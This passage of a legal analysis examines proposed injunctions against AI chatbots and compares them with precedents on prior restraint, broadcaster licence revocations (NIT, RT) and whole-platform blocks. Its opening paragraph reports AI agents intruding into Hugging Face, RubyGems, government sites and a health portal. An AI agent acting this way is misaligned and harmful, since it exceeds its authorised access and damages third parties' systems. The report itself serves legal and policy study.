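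The motion also cited a very different kind of harm, intrusions by OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and attacked RubyGems, which distributes software. They had also tried to hack US government websites and had gained access to an Australian portal for health statistics. The European Commission has been asking OpenAI about similar intrusions. The motion also relied on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies, according to Walker and Lotz.

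Neither of the two broad orders would help with both problems. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT would not stop an agent from entering a company's server, and a halt to new models would leave teenagers talking to the current one, which may be less safe than its replacement. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that experts had found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If that is right, an order delaying the new version would have prolonged the harm to users.

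Consumer law also fits the intrusions badly. Hugging Face is not a Florida consumer whom OpenAI deceived, and the intrusions relate to the original suit mainly because OpenAI called its technology safe. The incidents may well justify controls on how OpenAI tests its agents, but they are weak evidence for most of what Florida claimed in June.

### What a judge weighs before a trial

A temporary injunction binds a company before anyone has proved the case against it, so judges demand strong reasons. *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order*, a ruling from November 2025, applies the usual federal test. The judge asked whether the plaintiff was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without an order, which side would suffer more, and what served the public interest. The plaintiff, Cameo, won a temporary order in a dispute over OpenAI's use of the name "Cameo"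 in the video app Sora, and OpenAI could obey the order by changing a name.

Florida's courts apply a similar test, and also ask whether money could repair the harm later. It plainly cannot repair a death. The state also has an advantage over a private plaintiff, who would have to prove irreparable harm. Florida appeal courts have presumed such harm when a government enforces its laws to protect the public, as in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005).

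Florida will have more difficulty with the rest of the test. It is most likely to win on the data of children under 13, where the rule is specific and the public would lose almost nothing if the company complied. Keeping every minor off ChatGPT requires much stronger proof, since it would also end homework help for teenagers the chatbot has never harmed. On new models, a county judge would be using a state consumer law to decide what a San Francisco company may build for users everywhere.

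Florida's own complaint weakens the case for the broad orders. To prove a design defect, Florida argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot". If so, the harm can be separated from the rest of the chatbot, and the judge could order OpenAI to change those features instead.

*Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a much narrower request. In April 2026 a woman asked a court to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend, who she said had used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her while stalking her. She also asked that OpenAI stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to use the service. Her request would block only him, and the evidence was about him.

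### Why closing an outlet is harder than punishing speech

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts treat it with more suspicion than a penalty afterwards. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a judge had shut down a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused officials of protecting gangsters, using a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. The officials could sue over any false article, but the state could not suppress future issues because of past ones. The Court allowed for exceptions, such as a ban on publishing troop movements in wartime.

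The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to cinemas in *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980). Texas law let a judge ban a cinema from showing obscene films in future because it had shown them before. Obscenity has no constitutional protection, so Texas could punish the owner for each obscene film. But such an order covered films that no court had examined, and an owner who defied it could be punished even if the film turned out to be lawful. The Court held that this was unconstitutional.

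Both cases involved nuisance laws, and Florida's tenth claim is that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. Calling it a nuisance will not help the state if the judge treats the chatbot like a newspaper. Florida could then seek penalties over particular answers, but would struggle to use those answers as grounds for blocking all the others.

The state has a better argument when the wrong is conduct rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop for a year because customers used it for prostitution. The closure affected book sales, but the law wasn't aimed at them. Taking a child's data without consent, or breaking into a server, looks more like the conduct in *Arcara* than like publishing a newspaper article. The Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok ruling was also based on concerns about data and foreign control. A judge would still have to ask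 whether the order fits the conduct, and a ban that keeps 17-year-olds off ChatGPT fits poorly if the wrong is collecting data from ten-year-olds.

### Speech or product

All of this depends on whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds.

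Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model should count as speech. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. For the liability claims, she treated the app as a product where they concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

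The ruling was preliminary, and the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court could review it. It leaves the question open for Florida's state judges. Two days before Conway ruled, a Georgia state court had rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. That court applied ordinary defamation law, including the constitutional rules on fault that protect publishers. Courts can therefore treat the same kind of output as a design problem in one suit and as a publication in another, depending on the plaintiff's complaint.

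Conway's distinction is probably the most useful for the Florida motion. An order to check ages, alert parents or stop prompting users to continue would regulate the design of the service. An order against first-person language would restrict how the chatbot talks, which is much closer to regulating expression. The halt to new models is hardest to classify, because it would block any defects in those models along with all the lawful output they might produce.

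### Keeping minors out

Excluding minors falls between banning a system and filtering its outputs. In principle, it removes the service from the people most at risk and leaves it available to everyone else. Character.AI adopted a narrower restriction before any court ordered it to. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters, whereas Florida's request would keep minors off ChatGPT altogether.

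The case shows that a company can make this change within a month, but little is publicly known about whether it protected the teenagers. The company could count how many stopped chatting on its own app, but that would not show whether they slept better, talked to friends or moved to another chatbot. Moving would have been easy. A Common Sense Media survey cited in the complaint found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions at least once. Some of those who left may also have lost something they relied on, as Replika's adult users did when its troubles in Italy began.

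A ban by age also depends on how accurate the age check is. Suppose a tenth of a service's users are under 18, and the check is right nine times out of ten for both minors and adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would block 90 of the 100 minors, but also 90 of the 900 adults. Half the people blocked would be adults, and ten minors would still get in. The company can let adults prove their age with an identity document or a selfie, which would restore access for most of them but require collecting more sensitive data. Italy's fine against Luka shows that a company can install an age check that works poorly.

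Minors have free speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to them. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier's request to order Snapchat to keep children off its app, finding that Florida's law on social media accounts was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). That November a federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the law and let the state enforce it for the time being. But in that case the legislature had at least passed a law about children's accounts, whereas the claims against OpenAI rest on general consumer, injury and nuisance law.

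Other states have chosen milder rules. California's "Adam's Law" requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to alert parents when a child turns off safety settings. Illinois bars AI from providing mental health treatment on its own, according to Scribner. These rules address the worst conversations in the complaint while still letting teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork. Florida's stronger request would be easier to defend if the state first showed that ChatGPT for Teens, with alerts of this kind, still failed to protect minors.

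### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had already withdrawn one model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on its own initiative. Released in May 2024, GPT-4o had a warm and often flattering manner, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made it too eager to agree. Several of the suits over suicides and delusions, including the Raine case, concern conversations with GPT-4o. Florida's complaint alleges that Altman pushed the model's release through without enough safety review.

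On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had the qualities people liked in it. It did not cite the lawsuits as a reason. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure understates demand because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o by then.

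Some users objected strongly to the withdrawal. OpenAI had removed the model once before, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but protests led it to restore the model for subscribers within days. This time thousands signed a petition, and many described losing a friend or a partner. Their distress was a real harm caused by the withdrawal, but it was also evidence of the attachment that worried the plaintiffs, so it is not simply a reason to keep the model.

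Retiring GPT-4o went further than a filter, because it removed all of the model's answers from ChatGPT, good and bad. But it caused little collateral blocking in the usual sense, since users kept the service and could ask a newer model the same questions. OpenAI also left versions of GPT-4o available to developers. A regulator worried about a model's general manner, which no one can switch off the way they can an image editor, could ask for the same kind of replacement. OpenAI could act without proving anything to a judge, and it could also reverse its decision, as it had in August. An order to withdraw GPT-4o in 2025 would have required proof that the model was markedly worse than its replacement, and the 52% figure is the sort of evidence a court would have wanted.

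### A request to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sought a much broader court order. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In 2025, a woman in Hawaii had asked a federal court to forbid the use of AI in that state, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The block requested in the new suit has no such geographical limit, which makes it the widest remedy sought in any case here.

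The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own public warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it harder for executives who gave them to tell a judge that the fear is absurd, but they don't prove that a particular model is dangerous or that halting it would remove the danger. The main California law also lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, so the non-profits may have to show a loss of their own before the court considers losses to others.

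The suit addresses OpenAI's complaint that Florida has singled out one company. An order against all five would reduce the advantage each gains when another stops, though developers outside the case could continue. Current users would keep their existing chatbots, but people who might have benefited from later models would lose out, and a court has no good way to estimate that loss. The order Florida requests would allow development to continue once independent safeguards are in place, which gives a judge a condition to enforce and the company a way to meet it.

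## RT and NIT: when a broadcaster loses its licence

American judges are reluctant to close a newspaper over what it has already printed, but European courts have upheld comparable measures against two television channels. In 2012 Moldova revoked the licence of NIT, a national channel, after imposing eleven smaller penalties on it in three years. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state channel RT five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, without trying a smaller penalty first.

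### Eleven penalties in Moldova

Moldova's 2006 broadcasting code required political balance, so a channel that gave one party airtime to promote its views had to give other parties time too. News reports had to be accurate, avoid misleading editing and headlines, and use several sources when covering a conflict.

The regulator, the Audiovisual Coordinating Council, could warn a channel, fine it, ban it from showing advertisements, suspend its licence or revoke it. The first draft of the code included only warnings, fines and revocation. Experts from the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, proposed adding advertising bans and suspensions as intermediate steps, and suggested reserving revocation for repeated serious breaches.

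NIT supported the Communist party, which lost power in 2009 and became the only opposition party in parliament. *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (European Court of Human Rights, 2022) lists the penalties NIT received before it lost its licence.

| Date | Penalty | Outcome in the Moldovan courts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2009 | Public warning | Not challenged |
| 6 November 2009 | Fine | Upheld |
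| 30 March 2010 | Public warning | Upheld |
| 15 September 2010 | Fine | Upheld |
| 29 October 2010 | No advertisements for three days | Quashed on procedural grounds |
| 10 November 2010 | Fine | Quashed on procedural grounds |
| 19 November 2010 | No advertisements for five days | Quashed on procedural grounds |
| 18 May 2011 | Public warning | Not challenged |
| 27 May 2011 | Fine | Not challenged |
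| 3 June 2011 | No advertisements for five days | Upheld, but only after the revocation |
| 24 June 2011 | Licence suspended for five days | Upheld, but only after the revocation |

Ten of the eleven concerned one-sided news and the failure to let people answer criticism. After losing three cases in court, the regulator started again with a warning in May 2011 and suspended the channel 37 days later. The penalties increased unevenly. Every fine was 5,400 lei (about €330), too little to matter much to a national channel. The regulator also went from a five-day suspension straight to revoking the licence, so nobody knows whether a month's suspension would have worked.

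In spring 2012 the regulator spent five days monitoring the main news bulletins of all five national channels and one radio station. NIT spent over an hour and a half on the governing alliance, and all but eight seconds of that coverage was negative. It spent 41 minutes on the Communists, of which 44 seconds were negative. Its bulletins compared one government leader to Hitler and called the leaders "criminals" and "bandits". On 5 April the regulator voted seven to one to revoke NIT's licence. It also warned the public channel, Moldova 1, which had favoured the ruling parties.

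### Why the court upheld the revocation

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against NIT by fourteen votes to three. The judges rejected the government's national security argument and seriously doubted that the bulletins incited violence or hatred. They accepted a more modest aim, giving viewers access to balanced and reliable news. One biased bulletin would not have justified closing a channel for that purpose, but the judges relied on the combined gravity of the breaches and on NIT's "defiance" in continuing after eleven penalties.

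Because revocation was the harshest penalty available, the judges also looked for safeguards against abuse. They found these:

- The code protected the regulator's independence, and six of its nine members had taken office before the change of government.
- The regulator decided in public and gave reasons. NIT received the monitoring report three days before the meeting and sent a representative.
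- NIT could challenge the decision in court and ask for a stay, meaning a pause in enforcement until the judges had ruled.
- NIT could still publish online, and did so until 2014.
- It could apply for a new licence after a year.

The count of eleven favours the government, because Moldovan courts had quashed three of the penalties and challenges to the two most recent were still pending when NIT lost its licence. The regulator was more careful than the Strasbourg judges, citing only six penalties and none of the quashed ones. Six is still a persistent pattern, so the difference probably would not have changed the result. But an authority that uses earlier penalties to justify a ban should count only those that survived a challenge.

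The three dissenters, Judges Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli, agreed that NIT was biased and that Moldova might have had good reasons to revoke its licence, but they objected to the procedure. Five days of monitoring could reflect one unusual week in politics, and good practice is to spread the sample over several months. Nobody had warned NIT that it might lose its licence at the meeting, and it was off the air within 24 hours. The Moldovan courts then refused a stay, partly because granting one might prejudge the case. NIT also appeared to be the only national channel that gave prominence to the opposition, so revoking its licence reduced the range of views that the measure was meant to protect.

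The dissenters called revocation the "nuclear option" and proposed minimum conditions for it. They said a regulator should first show that the channel has been biased over a long period, raise the penalties gradually and give a final warning. The channel should then have a chance to ask a judge for a stay before it goes off the air, unless there is a serious and imminent threat to something like national security. Moldovan viewers had already had three years of biased news from NIT, so a few more weeks would have done little extra harm, and a final warning might have persuaded the channel to change.

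### The EU's ban on RT

On 1 March 2022 the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, banned anyone from broadcasting content from Sputnik or the listed channels of RT, both Russian state outlets. The ban covered television, internet providers, video platforms and apps. RT France, which had operated since 2017, challenged the ban and pointed out that the French regulator had never sanctioned the channel. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the challenge on 27 July 2022 in *RT France v Council of the European Union*.

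The court considered milder measures, including a ban in only some countries, a ban on certain types of content, and an on-screen banner or warning. It held that removing particular content was "practically impossible" on a rolling news channel, and that a warning would have limited effect. The first point is fairly convincing, because a regulator cannot review a live discussion before viewers see it. The judges gave no evidence for the second, such as research on how viewers respond to labels.

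The Council's choice of aims also made the milder measures easier to reject. Besides protecting public order in the EU, the Council wanted to put "maximum pressure" on Russia to end the war, and a warning label puts no pressure on Russia. Counting pressure in a ban's favour raises the same problem as it did with the Fable 5 shutdown.

The Council had evidence of both who controlled RT France and what the channel did. State control mattered because it connected the programmes to the war. RT France belonged to a Russian association funded almost entirely by the state. The RT group's editor-in-chief had described the group as an "information arm" for use against the West in wartime, and RT France could not point to any law or public document that guaranteed its independence. The court also examined broadcasts from the first four days of the invasion, in which guests called the attack defensive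 and presenters rarely challenged them. RT France's editors had invited these guests knowing their views.

The war mattered most to the judges' decision. They accepted that acting at once was justified because the first days of the war were crucial for influencing public opinion. They also relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war", and held that such propaganda includes repeated support for an illegal war already under way. If the case had concerned ordinary political reporting, a court would have protected a channel's right to broadcast an unpopular view much more strongly.

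The court also stressed that the ban was temporary and reversible. It was due to end on 31 July 2022 unless the Council renewed it, and RT France could still carry out research and interviews in the EU and broadcast elsewhere. The judges held that the ban could continue only while both the war and the propaganda by Russia and its media continued, but RT France could not end either by itself. NIT could at least reapply after a year, and xAI can end the Dutch restriction on Grok by fixing the image function.

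The ban was still in force in July 2026, more than four years after it began. That month, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-67/25* (2026) dealt with three people in Germany accused of posting RT videos in 2023 on a free website funded only by reader donations. The judges held that the ban covers anyone responsible for making the content available, whether or not they do it as a business. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-67/25* (2026), the ban also applies regardless of how much they post or for how long.

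### Criticism of the RT judgment

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, described the General Court's ruling as an arguably "deeply-problematic" application of European law on free expression. The court cited the NIT judgment repeatedly, and a comparison of the two cases supports their concern. An independent regulator monitored NIT, penalised it and heard its representative before revoking the licence, whereas governments banned RT France by a political decision and the court rejected RT France's complaint about the right to be heard. The Strasbourg judges also gave particular importance to NIT's freedom to continue on the internet, a freedom the EU's ban took away from RT.

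The best reply comes from the NIT dissenters. Even they would let a state that can demonstrate a serious and imminent threat close a channel before a judge has considered a stay. A war on the EU's border fits that exception much better than one-sided news about a Moldovan coalition does. Gradual penalties would also have been too slow, since the Council was worried about the first days of the invasion and Moldova's penalties had taken three years. This reply justifies the emergency measure better than it justifies the later years of the ban. By autumn 2022 the governments had had time to hear RT France, test whether labels worked and ask an independent body to review the evidence.

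Another objection is that the ban is too broad. Voorhoof (2022), in *EU silences Russian state media*, noted that it also affects reporting by European journalists, and quoted the European Federation of Journalists: "Combating disinformation with censorship is a mistake". According to an article in Time, the European Commission's guidance to social media companies was broad enough to cover users who post an RT clip to refute it. An exception for quotation and criticism would have helped with this without letting RT back on the air.

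### Ofcom's test of the operator

Ofcom, the regulator investigating X over Grok, recorded 15 breaches between 2012 and 2017 by TV Novosti, the Russian organisation that held RT's British licences. About half concerned accuracy or impartiality. Ofcom's staff met RT's editors several times and explained the rules. In 2018 Ofcom found seven more breaches of the impartiality rules, in programmes about the Salisbury poisonings, Syria and Ukraine, and in 2019 it fined TV Novosti £200,000. RT kept its licences, and Ofcom recorded no further breach for almost four years.

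After the invasion, Ofcom opened 29 investigations into programmes broadcast on three days. On 18 March 2022, before deciding any of them, it revoked all three licences with immediate effect. It acted under its duty to make sure that only a "fit and proper" person holds a broadcasting licence. According to Ofcom's *Notice of a decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, the central consideration is whether the operator can be expected to broadcast responsibly.

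Ofcom uses the fit-and-proper test to judge what an operator is likely to do next, based on evidence that can include past breaches, the company's cooperation and even its conduct outside broadcasting. An impartiality investigation covers only whether a particular programme broke the rules. Because Ofcom must revoke the licence of a company that fails the fit-and-proper test, it sets a high threshold. TV Novosti passed with 22 recorded breaches and failed four years later without a new one, so the test involves more than counting breaches.

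A new Russian law had changed the company's ability to comply with impartiality rules. Journalists faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading supposedly false information about the armed forces, and the authorities reportedly treated calling the invasion a war as false. Ofcom concluded that a Russian state broadcaster could not obey this law and also report impartially on Ukraine. If so, a larger fine would have been useless, because gradual penalties work only on a company that can change. Ofcom did not treat state funding as decisive in itself, since that would exclude many foreign broadcasters and leave British viewers with fewer points of view.

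The procedure was quick. Ofcom told TV Novosti of its plan on 8 March, asked for a reply within two days and then extended the deadline to 15 March. The company declined to respond in full, saying it had too little time and no access to British lawyers. RT was already off British television because of the EU sanctions. Ofcom argued that RT could return at any time, but while it was off air, waiting a few more weeks would not have harmed viewers and would have made the decision harder to criticise. Ofcom later found breaches in all 29 investigations and called them serious and repeated. These findings support its prediction, but it could not have known them when it acted.

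### What the EU ban achieved

The ban appears to have sharply reduced RT's audience. A 2022 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that traffic from the EU to websites linked to RT and Sputnik's parent company fell by 74% on average, according to the wiki article *Censorship in the European Union*.

The effect on what people wrote was smaller. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026) studied 677,780 tweets by 146,633 Twitter users in seven European countries. They compared users connected to RT or Sputnik with unconnected users, inside and outside the EU, before and after the ban. This triple-difference design removes changes that affected everyone in the EU and changes that affected connected users everywhere. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7% among connected users in the EU. In a simpler comparison between EU and non-EU users, the fall was 13.6%.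 Other suppliers of pro-Russian material did not make up for the fall.

In an earlier version, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025) put the fall at 10.9%, so its exact size depends on the data and method. They suggested that the ban worked by removing the outlets that set the topics for others. They also found in an experiment that the ban made people less satisfied with free speech, especially those in the political centre.

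These results suggest that the ban was more than symbolic. But most pro-Russian tweeting continued, and the study measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. It also cannot show whether labels would have achieved a similar reduction, the question the General Court had to answer when it decided that the ban was necessary.

### What carries over to AI

NIT's editors chose every item in a bulletin, and every viewer saw the same bulletin. Five days of recordings were therefore a complete record of what the channel told the public in those bulletins, even if the period was too short. A chatbot's answers depend on its users' questions, and most conversations are private. A regulator that counts harmful answers is partly measuring what people ask, and test questions written to draw harmful answers, like those cited in Florida's complaint, do not solve this problem. To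 find out how often the system does harm in normal use, the regulator would need a sample of ordinary conversations with the users' identities removed.

The difference also affects blame. RT France invited guests whose views it knew, whereas an AI company cannot foresee each answer its system gives. But the company can find out that the system gives a certain kind of harmful answer. If it then leaves the fault in place, it is making a choice much like an editor's, and repeated penalties for that fault are fair evidence of defiance.

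Gradual penalties also depend on the regulator dealing with the same thing each time. NIT in 2012 was recognisably the channel Moldova had warned in 2009. An AI company may replace its model several times in three years, and a new version may lack the old fault or have a worse one. Breaches by an old model are therefore weak evidence about its successor until someone has tested both. They are better evidence about the company, which stays the same and decides how much testing to do before each release.

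The fit-and-proper test suits this situation because it judges the company. An authority could ask whether a company reports faults honestly, repairs them on time and keeps its promises. In the Grok case, the authority would count the false assurance from xAI's lawyers against the company, as well as the images. But an operator that fails the test loses everything it offers under the licence, so a company with a careless image team could also lose a good translation service. The test is therefore better suited to dishonesty or an inability to comply, which affect all of a company's products, than to a fault in one model.

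Regulators would have to allow more time between penalties for some AI faults. An editor can obey a warning in the next evening's news. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a new filter, and a fault that requires retraining could take months to fix. If a regulator moved from warning to suspension in 37 days, as Moldova did in 2011, it might punish a company that was already fixing the fault as fast as it could.

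Moldova's advertising bans are worth copying because they cost the channel money without taking away anything viewers were likely to miss. A regulator could similarly stop an AI company from selling new subscriptions or adding users until it fixes a fault. South Korea did much the same when it paused DeepSeek downloads while existing users kept access.

The RT judgment's argument against partial measures applies poorly to chatbots. Nobody can check a live television discussion before it goes out, but an output filter can check each chatbot answer before the user sees it. An authority that wants to ban a chatbot therefore has to test the filter and show how much harm remains, rather than assume, as the General Court did for rolling news, that removing the harmful content is impossible.

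## Blocking whole platforms: what courts have required

A website is easier to block in part than a rolling news channel, because an authority can usually identify the page or video that breaks the law, but governments have often blocked the whole site. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against them since 2012, and French judges have recently ruled against blocks on TikTok, the shopping site Shein and the streaming site Kick. Courts upheld bans on X in Brazil and TikTok in the United States, but neither ruling depended on how much bad content the platform carried.

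### Google Sites and YouTube in Turkey

Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on a website built with Google Sites. In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli, Turkey, ordered a block on another Google site, whose owner was charged with insulting the memory of Atatürk. The next day the telecommunications directorate, which carries out such orders, told the court that it could block that site only by blocking all of Google Sites. The court agreed, and Yıldırım lost access to his own site. He suggested blocking only the offending address, but the court again followed the directorate's advice. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), he still could not reach his site in April 2012, although the case against the other owner had apparently ended 13 months earlier.

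The European Court of Human Rights' *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned a much larger service, YouTube. A court in Ankara blocked the site in May 2008 over ten videos it considered insulting to Atatürk, and the block lasted almost two and a half years. Three law lecturers challenged it in 2010. Two of them pointed out that six of the videos were gone and that nobody in Turkey could open the other four. The Turkish judges answered that people in other countries could still watch those four, and that the lecturers had no right to object because they were not parties to the case. The government later told the European Court that YouTube had ignored a notice to remove the videos, and that Turkey had no system for filtering single pages on foreign websites.

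The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of free expression in both cases, mainly because Turkish law let a court block a particular publication but not the whole service that hosted it. In March 2015, before the judgment on YouTube, Turkey passed a law that expressly allows a whole-site block when officials cannot block the offending content alone or when blocking that content would not stop the offence. A parliament can easily remove this protection by passing such a law, so the other requirements matter more in the long run.

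The YouTube judgment also deals with who may complain. In 2014 the court had rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music sites, partly because he could easily find music elsewhere. The lecturers had a better claim because they published their own videos on YouTube and had no equivalent platform. (One of them was Yaman Akdeniz, who later counted the Grok posts that Turkey blocked.) If judges applied the same reasoning to a chatbot, a researcher who had built a project on one model might have a case even if a casual user with several alternatives did not.

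### The Russian cases

On 23 June 2020 the European Court of Human Rights decided four Russian cases together. Voorhoof (2020), in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia, OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, sorts them by the kind of blocking involved. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), Kharitonov's website was blocked because it shared an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, with a banned site. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), the authorities had blocked an entire site over one prohibited item and kept it blocked after the owner removed the item.

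The most important of the four is the European Court of Human Rights' *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020). In March 2014 Russia's Prosecutor General asked the telecoms regulator, Roskomnadzor, to block three opposition news sites. Two had written sympathetically about protests in support of people on trial for disorder at a Moscow demonstration. The third, founded by the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, had shown a picture of a pamphlet urging Crimeans not to surrender. Roskomnadzor blocked all three the next day without a court order. Its notices gave only the sites' domain names, so the owners could not tell which pages to remove. The owner of Kasparov's site guessed that the picture was the problem, replaced it, and asked Roskomnadzor to restore access, but got no answer.

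The owner of one of these sites, OOO Mediafokus, later opened a new one. Russia blocked the new site as a "mirror" of the old one, again without identifying any offending content. In January 2023 the Strasbourg court found another violation, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. A regulator could face a similar question when a company replaces a banned model with a new version. The new version would have the same name and owner, but the regulator would still have to show that it has the old model's fault.

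### Five requirements

Taken together, the judgments require the following of an authority that wants to block a whole site:

1. A clear legal basis. The law has to define who may block what, precisely enough for a site's owner to foresee it. Russia had a law on blocking, but it let the Prosecutor General act over any breach of the rules on public gatherings, however trivial.
2. Attention to collateral blocking. The authority and the courts must weigh the lawful material that the public will lose. The three Russian sites said that tens of thousands of their articles had disappeared overnight.
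3. A check of narrower means. Somebody has to find out whether blocking a single page would be enough. The court in Denizli failed here because it repeated the directorate's opinion without testing it.
4. Notice. The owner must learn what is unlawful, and ordinarily have a chance to remove it or object before the block begins.
5. Review by a court. The judges must examine whether the block is necessary and proportionate. The Moscow courts had asked only whether the officials had acted within their powers.

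In the Flavus case, the European Court of Human Rights called blocking an entire website an "extreme measure", comparable to banning a newspaper or a television station. It held that such a block needs its own justification, separate from the reasons for removing the unlawful content. Russia gave no reason for blocking the remaining articles, so the court found that the measure had no legitimate aim.

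It is less clear whether the court would accept any block of a whole site that also carries lawful content. The court left room for one by requiring a separate justification, but it also described any "indiscriminate" block that affects lawful content as arbitrary. The two statements are consistent if "indiscriminate" means that nobody considered the lawful content. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque took a stricter view in a separate opinion in the Yıldırım case. He listed eleven minimum criteria for a blocking law, including limits on a block's duration and territory, and argued that a measure aimed at illegal content always fails if it indiscriminately blocks lawful content too. That rule works reasonably well for websites, where somebody can nearly always remove the illegal page. But it would rule out banning a chatbot whose harmful ability engineers cannot separate from its other abilities,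 however serious the harm.

The notice requirement needs to be adapted somewhat for AI, because a chatbot's answer has no web address and does not exist until someone asks for it. A regulator could instead describe the type of harmful answer and supply the prompts that produced it, so that the company can reproduce the fault. The US Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern, so by this standard it was hardly better than Roskomnadzor's notices.

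### TikTok in New Caledonia

On 13 May 2024 riots began in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, while France was considering a constitutional amendment to change who could vote in local elections. Over the next two days armed groups fought, several people died, and prisoners in the capital, Nouméa, mutinied and tried to escape. Rioters destroyed public buildings and set up roadblocks, where they attacked people who tried to pass. The prime minister decided on 14 May to block TikTok, and the local telecommunications operator did so the next day. On 15 May France also declared a state of emergency, which lasted twelve days. The prime minister ended the block on 29 May.

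Two campaign groups, the Ligue des droits de l'homme and La Quadrature du Net, challenged the block together with several individuals. Their request for an urgent suspension failed that same month. According to *TikTok in New Caledonia*, published by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the judge found no evidence that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for the claimants. In its full ruling on 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled the prime minister's decision. TikTok had already been back for ten months, so the ruling's only benefit to users in New Caledonia was the precedent it set.

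The legal basis was contested. France's emergency law of 1955 lets the interior minister cut off an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism, but the government did not claim that TikTok was doing so. It relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War, under which the executive may take essential measures that no statute provides for. The Conseil d'État accepted this. It held that the executive may normally interrupt an online service only where a law allows it, but that it may go further in exceptional circumstances if three conditions are met, which the Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* sets out in English:

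- The block is indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events.
- No technical alternative that restricts rights less is immediately available.
- The block is temporary and lasts no longer than it takes to find and introduce such an alternative.

The judges found that the riots were serious enough. They accepted that people were using TikTok to share calls to violence, that its algorithms spread them very quickly, and that the government had no other technical means ready on 14 May. The prime minister could therefore lawfully have blocked all of TikTok for a short time.

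The block was unlawful because the prime minister had imposed it for an indefinite period that depended only on how long the disorder continued. He should have limited it to the time needed to work out a narrower measure, perhaps with TikTok's help, such as switching off certain functions. If TikTok had offered on the third day to disable those functions in New Caledonia, his decision would not have required him to restore the rest of the platform.

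This condition would be very useful for AI because it makes the authority start work on a milder measure as soon as the ban begins. The order against Fable 5, which applied "until further notice", would have failed the condition. Malaysia's block on Grok would have come closer to meeting it, since the block was to last until effective safeguards were in place. The EU's ban on RT lasts as long as the war and the propaganda continue, the kind of open-ended link that the Conseil d'État rejected.

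The rest of the ruling is more generous to the government than it needed to be. It contains no figures on how many violent videos TikTok carried, and it does not address whether rioters moved to the other social networks, which stayed open. It also treats an old, general doctrine about emergencies as a foreseeable legal basis for blocking a social network, which is hard to reconcile with the European Court of Human Rights' demand for precise rules. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. Under the ruling, a government may block a chatbot during a riot without a statute, provided the order includes a suitable time limit.

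### Shein and Kick in Paris

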